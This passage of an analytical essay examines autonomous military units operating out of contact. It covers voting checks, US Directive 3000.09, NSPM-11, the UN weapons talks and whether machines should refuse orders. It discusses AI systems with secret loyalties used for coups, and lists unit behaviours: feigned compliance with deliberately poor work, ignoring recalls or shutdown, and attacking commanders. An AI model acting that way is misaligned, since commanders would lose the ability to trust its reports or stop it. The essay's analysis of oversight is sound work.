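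Units that can still reach their neighbours can check each other's conclusions by majority vote. If three units each have an independent 1% chance of misidentifying an object, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. If they all err for the same reason, voting leaves the chance at 1%. If only a tenth of each unit's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, mostly because of that shared cause.

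The software reviewers in the Anthropic study show how a check can become a formality. A check would work better if each unit identified the object from its own sensor data before receiving another unit's answer. But checking takes time, and the Patriot crew had only a minute. It also requires transmissions that could reveal the units' positions. A faulty or captured unit can send different answers to different neighbours. A group needs at least four members to withstand one such unit, unless signatures prevent it from altering messages. Butler and colleagues call for methods that can handle such behaviour in large fleets with intermittent links.

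Giving every unit a veto is safer than letting a majority authorise an action, but vetoes block some useful actions. If ten units each object wrongly 5% of the time, independently of one another, they will block about 40% of sound actions. That may be acceptable before a drone enters a crowded area, but not each time a rescue boat changes course. A vote should never replace the fresh human approval required for a new use of force, since all the units may have made the same mistake.

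A commander can also limit how many units operate out of contact at once. With a limit of 100, one shared fault can affect at most 100 units at a time. But smaller groups don't necessarily behave better. Shen and colleagues varied the structure of their business teams and their size, from 3 to 16 agents, and found that these changes made little difference to the ethics gap. Perfect planning is also hard in the worst case even for two machines, so reducing a group from 1,000 to 100 doesn't remove that problem.

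Limiting the size of the group is most useful if the commander learns something from it before sending more units. A first group of 50 might reveal a software fault or a false satellite signal while the other 950 are still at base. This takes less work than maintaining four different models, and it can reveal faults that all four would share. But the commander has to wait for the first group to return or report, which could delay a rescue by hours or give an enemy time to prepare for the rest.

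## What law and policy require, and when a machine should refuse

Law and policy, rather than commanders, fix some of a field unit's limits in advance. For ten years, one American rule dealt directly with armed machines that lose their communications link.

### The American rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classified weapons by who chooses the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator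 had not already selected.

A drone could therefore finish an attack on a truck that its operator had marked before the link failed. If the truck had gone, the drone could not pick another one.

The clause did not ban machines that choose targets while out of contact. A drone designed to do so counted as autonomous, and three senior officials had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Some autonomous weapons could skip this review, including supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles, as long as they did not select people as targets. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the review's requirements.

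The directive also excluded unarmed platforms, so it did not apply to most of the choices a field unit makes about routes, sensing and supplies. It did not cover an unarmed scout that reported a target, even if another machine attacked based on that report.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and omits its lost-communications clause. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone programmed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it would still need the review.

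The change therefore matters mainly when makers don't intend this behaviour. The old clause required engineers to rule it out by design. The new text covers accidental target selection only through its general requirements on testing and minimising failures, though these do list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An explicit rule gives testers something definite to check, and the Pentagon would lose little by restoring it.

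Michael Horowitz, who was then in charge of the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). But some of the smaller changes affect units out of contact. A weapon must now complete an attack within a geographic area, as well as a time frame, that fits its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so a weapon without a link must end the attack. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the limit on area.

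Another change extended the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment such as incoming drones. The exemption applies only if an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the link fails, the operator can't step in, and the directive has no specific rule for what a boat's defensive gun should do.

Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

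### The update ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had published no revision by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

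The memorandum requires military AI to be both "robust" and "controllable". A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some it was not designed for. A controllable one lets people monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. A drone that continues its mission while jammed is robust, but nobody can monitor or correct it until contact returns. The memorandum contains no guidance on which quality should take priority when the two conflict. Expiry times and locked hardware partly address this conflict, because people put them in place while they still have control.

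Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. The Tornado shot down over Kuwait shows why preventing friendly fire matters for units with poor communications.

Congress may write its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The weapons would also need a way for people to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense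 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

A drone with a radio-operated off switch might satisfy the Senate wording even though jamming would make the switch useless. To cover a lost link, the law would have to require the weapon to end its attack by itself when nobody can reach it, at least if the attack was allowed because an operator could intervene.

### What counts as the weapon

The CSIS analysts who described the two layers of military AI want the update to cover the upper layer too, because software that directs a force can select targets and order attacks without a physical body. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can do this without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one.

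Suppose an AI controller orders a drone to destroy a bridge, no person confirms the target, and the link then fails. The drone attacks the bridge. The present definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires a person to have selected the target, and nobody did, though the drone resembles one because it made no choice itself. CSIS's definition would treat the controller as having made the choice. Senior officials would then have to review the controller before anyone fielded it, and they could examine the orders it writes for units that may lose contact.

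However, the definition is very broad. The analysts want it to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include the software that schedules ammunition deliveries. Three senior officials could not review every update to all of those systems. Reviewers would also need to test the controller and its drones together, with the link cut for part of the test.

Noah Tan makes a narrower proposal in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which is to keep the existing categories but clarify their boundaries. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one.

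Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation counts as a specific group a person can select, but a model of tank does not. Tan says hunting the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement. It is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the first attack would be held responsible for an unlawful one that followed.

A swarm with a working link could refer the question to a person, but without one its software has to apply whichever reading its makers chose. A loose reading might let it attack a tank that was never in the formation. A reasonable rule would let it attack only vehicles that some sensor had followed continuously since the person selected them. In Tan's example, the drones arrived too late to do this themselves, so they should not attack unless another aircraft had tracked the tanks and passed on their positions.

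Tan also points out that people sometimes restrict a weapon more than its technology requires. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a drone were set to attack without that decision after losing its link, it would become an autonomous weapon partway through its flight.

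The two proposals are compatible, and Tan also wants the update to cover AI agents that plan and carry out military actions. His clarification is more urgent for units out of contact, because it would settle what a machine may do when it can't reach an operator. CSIS's change would mostly improve what happens before launch.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. At a meeting in November 2024, Russia used up much of a day by blocking the rules of procedure, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). Supporters of new rules have also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. AlgeriaTech reports that 166 states backed a resolution there in December 2024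 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group finished three years of work. Its 128 participating states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

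Campaigners then pressed the convention's November conference to order treaty negotiations, a demand Stop Killer Robots had made in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, governments agreed to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to draft the text but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

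Earlier texts include measures that would suit a machine without a communications link. The expert group's 2023 report recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. That year the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as possible precautions. The September 2026 text was not yet public when news agencies reported the agreement, so it was unclear how much of this language it kept.

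A machine can keep to limits on time and area without receiving any messages, although false satellite signals can still cause errors. A requirement that people be able to intervene is much harder to meet during jamming, and countries disagree most about this kind of human control.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The rules would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons' use, and would require human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapons off in time. Taken strictly, the requirement that humans be able to intervene would forbid an autonomous attack whenever the link was down.

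Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the United States has preferred voluntary commitments over new international law. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. American officials object to the word "control", and the American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can in principle exercise that judgment before launch, so a later loss of contact does not necessarily violate the standard. Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and has resisted binding rules.

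China has supported a ban on only a narrow class of weapons. Its papers for the talks describe an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human intervention throughout its operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by itself. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so a treaty on these terms would prohibit very little that anyone is likely to build. For example, it would not cover a drone that accepts a recall order, even if enemy jamming kept the order from reaching it.

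### Why soldiers may refuse

Rules like these mainly restrain commanders who want to follow them. Soldiers are a check on commanders who don't, because they have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a superior's order is no defence to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. Armies generally presume that other orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one takes a risk.

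Human refusal is an unreliable check on unlawful orders. When American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, a few soldiers refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown out. These acts saved some people but came too late for most. A court martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder, although he said he had followed orders.

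Refusals have also helped to defeat attempts to seize power. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But enough people have to refuse. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in May 1989, China's leaders found other commanders who were willing to do so.

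Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. If machines that obey one leader can do the same work, the leader no longer needs those people. The researchers also warn that a developer could build secret loyalties into an AI system that behaves normally in tests. They want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups and to audit systems for secret loyalties.

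The argument applies to a controller as well as to a human leader. If every field unit obeys every order from the controller, anyone who corrupts the controller commands the whole force, and so does a misaligned controller. Units that could refuse some orders would limit the damage.

Machines that can refuse orders would be a different kind of check from an army of people, though. In 1991 the plotters had to persuade many officers, each of whom could decide independently. Ten thousand drones running one model will tend to accept or refuse an order together, and a single software update could remove the ability to refuse from all of them. A force that wants this protection therefore has to control who can change the software at least as carefully as who can give orders.

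### Machines that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents, above all those with government power, should be designed to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they serve tell them not to. They call an agent that is loyal to its user but willing to break the law an "AI henchman". In their view, the law can place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and the people behind an agent would still be responsible for its actions.

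Under current American policy, responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official also said that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive on autonomous weapons. That overstates the requirement, because the directive allows autonomous weapons after review.

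The Pentagon also distrusts limits set by suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

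A fair reason for this is that an elected government shouldn't discover in wartime that a supplier has decided which orders its drones will accept. But refusing unlawful orders is compatible with "any lawful use". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A government could write the rules for refusal itself, publish them and have the courts or the legislature check them.

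### The case against machines that refuse

A unit that can refuse an order to attack might also refuse to be corrected. Researchers who want AI systems to stay correctable worry that training a model to resist bad orders could make it more willing to resist orders in general. A misaligned unit might then reject a recall and cite the law as its reason. An investigator would find it hard to tell that unit from one that refused because it was trying to follow the law.

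The unit may also be wrong to refuse. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the unit refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Over 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and probably the unlawful one, so only about one refusal in 100 would be right.

Refusal could still be worthwhile. In an invented example, each mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm and obeying the unlawful order would do 1,000. The ability to refuse then prevents 950 units of harm on average and causes 100. If obeying the order would do only 50 units of harm, the ability to refuse causes more harm than it prevents. This suggests keeping refusal for grave and irreversible acts. The ability to refuse would be worth much more under a commander who often gives unlawful orders.

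An enemy could exploit a machine's refusals by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries or pretending to surrender. The law of war forbids both tricks, but some forces would use them anyway. The harm depends on what the machine does when it refuses.

| What the unit does | Main danger if it is wrong | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire on people or objects the law protects | It misses a lawful attack, which people may be able to order again | What its sensors show |
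| Declines a whole task and records why | Someone may be relying on the task | The task's purpose and likely effects |
| Pretends to comply but does the task badly | Commanders can no longer trust its reports | As much as for an open refusal, with nobody able to check |
| Ignores a recall or an order to shut down | Nobody can stop a unit that has gone wrong | Whether the order to stop is itself unlawful |
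| Uses force against its own commander | It attacks its own side because of a mistake | Who holds lawful authority |

Holding fire carries the least risk, and designers can allow it without allowing anything lower in the table. They could let a unit refuse orders to use force but not orders to stop. Engineers could put the recall in separate hardware, so that the model that judges whether an attack is lawful cannot override it.

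A weakness of this arrangement is that a corrupt commander could order the machines guarding a parliament to stand down, and they would obey. People could take the machines' place, but nobody may be able to undo what an armed machine does if it cannot be stopped. Missions where stopping can itself kill, such as carrying a casualty, need a separate rule.

### What a unit out of contact can know

A bad controller can give its units unlawful orders, and it can also lie to them, for example by labelling a hospital as a barracks. Once the link is lost, the controller cannot send new lies, but the unit still has the false label and can check it only against its own sensors.

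In the clearest cases, a unit's own sensors can be enough to justify holding fire. The unit may detect an ambulance, children in a courtyard or soldiers with their hands up that its distant controller doesn't know about. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. Holding fire in these cases is hardly disobedience, since the unit is doing what the law requires of its commander.

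Other judgements need facts that the unit lacks. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone might be able to count the civilians near a bridge, but after three hours without contact it has no current information about how much destroying the bridge would help in the battle. When an attack's lawfulness depends on such facts, it is safer for the unit to wait for contact, as the requirement for fresh human approval would make it do anyway.

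A coup is the hardest crime for a unit to recognise. The order may carry a general's genuine signature, and whether it is lawful may depend on a constitutional dispute that even lawyers find difficult. Designers could avoid relying on the unit's judgement by locking its weapons inside its own country unless two separate institutions, such as the defence ministry and a court, had each signed a release before launch. The unit would then need to check only its location and the signatures it held. Organisers of a coup could fake the satellite signals it uses to find its location or replace the locks, but either would require help from more people, some of whom might refuse.
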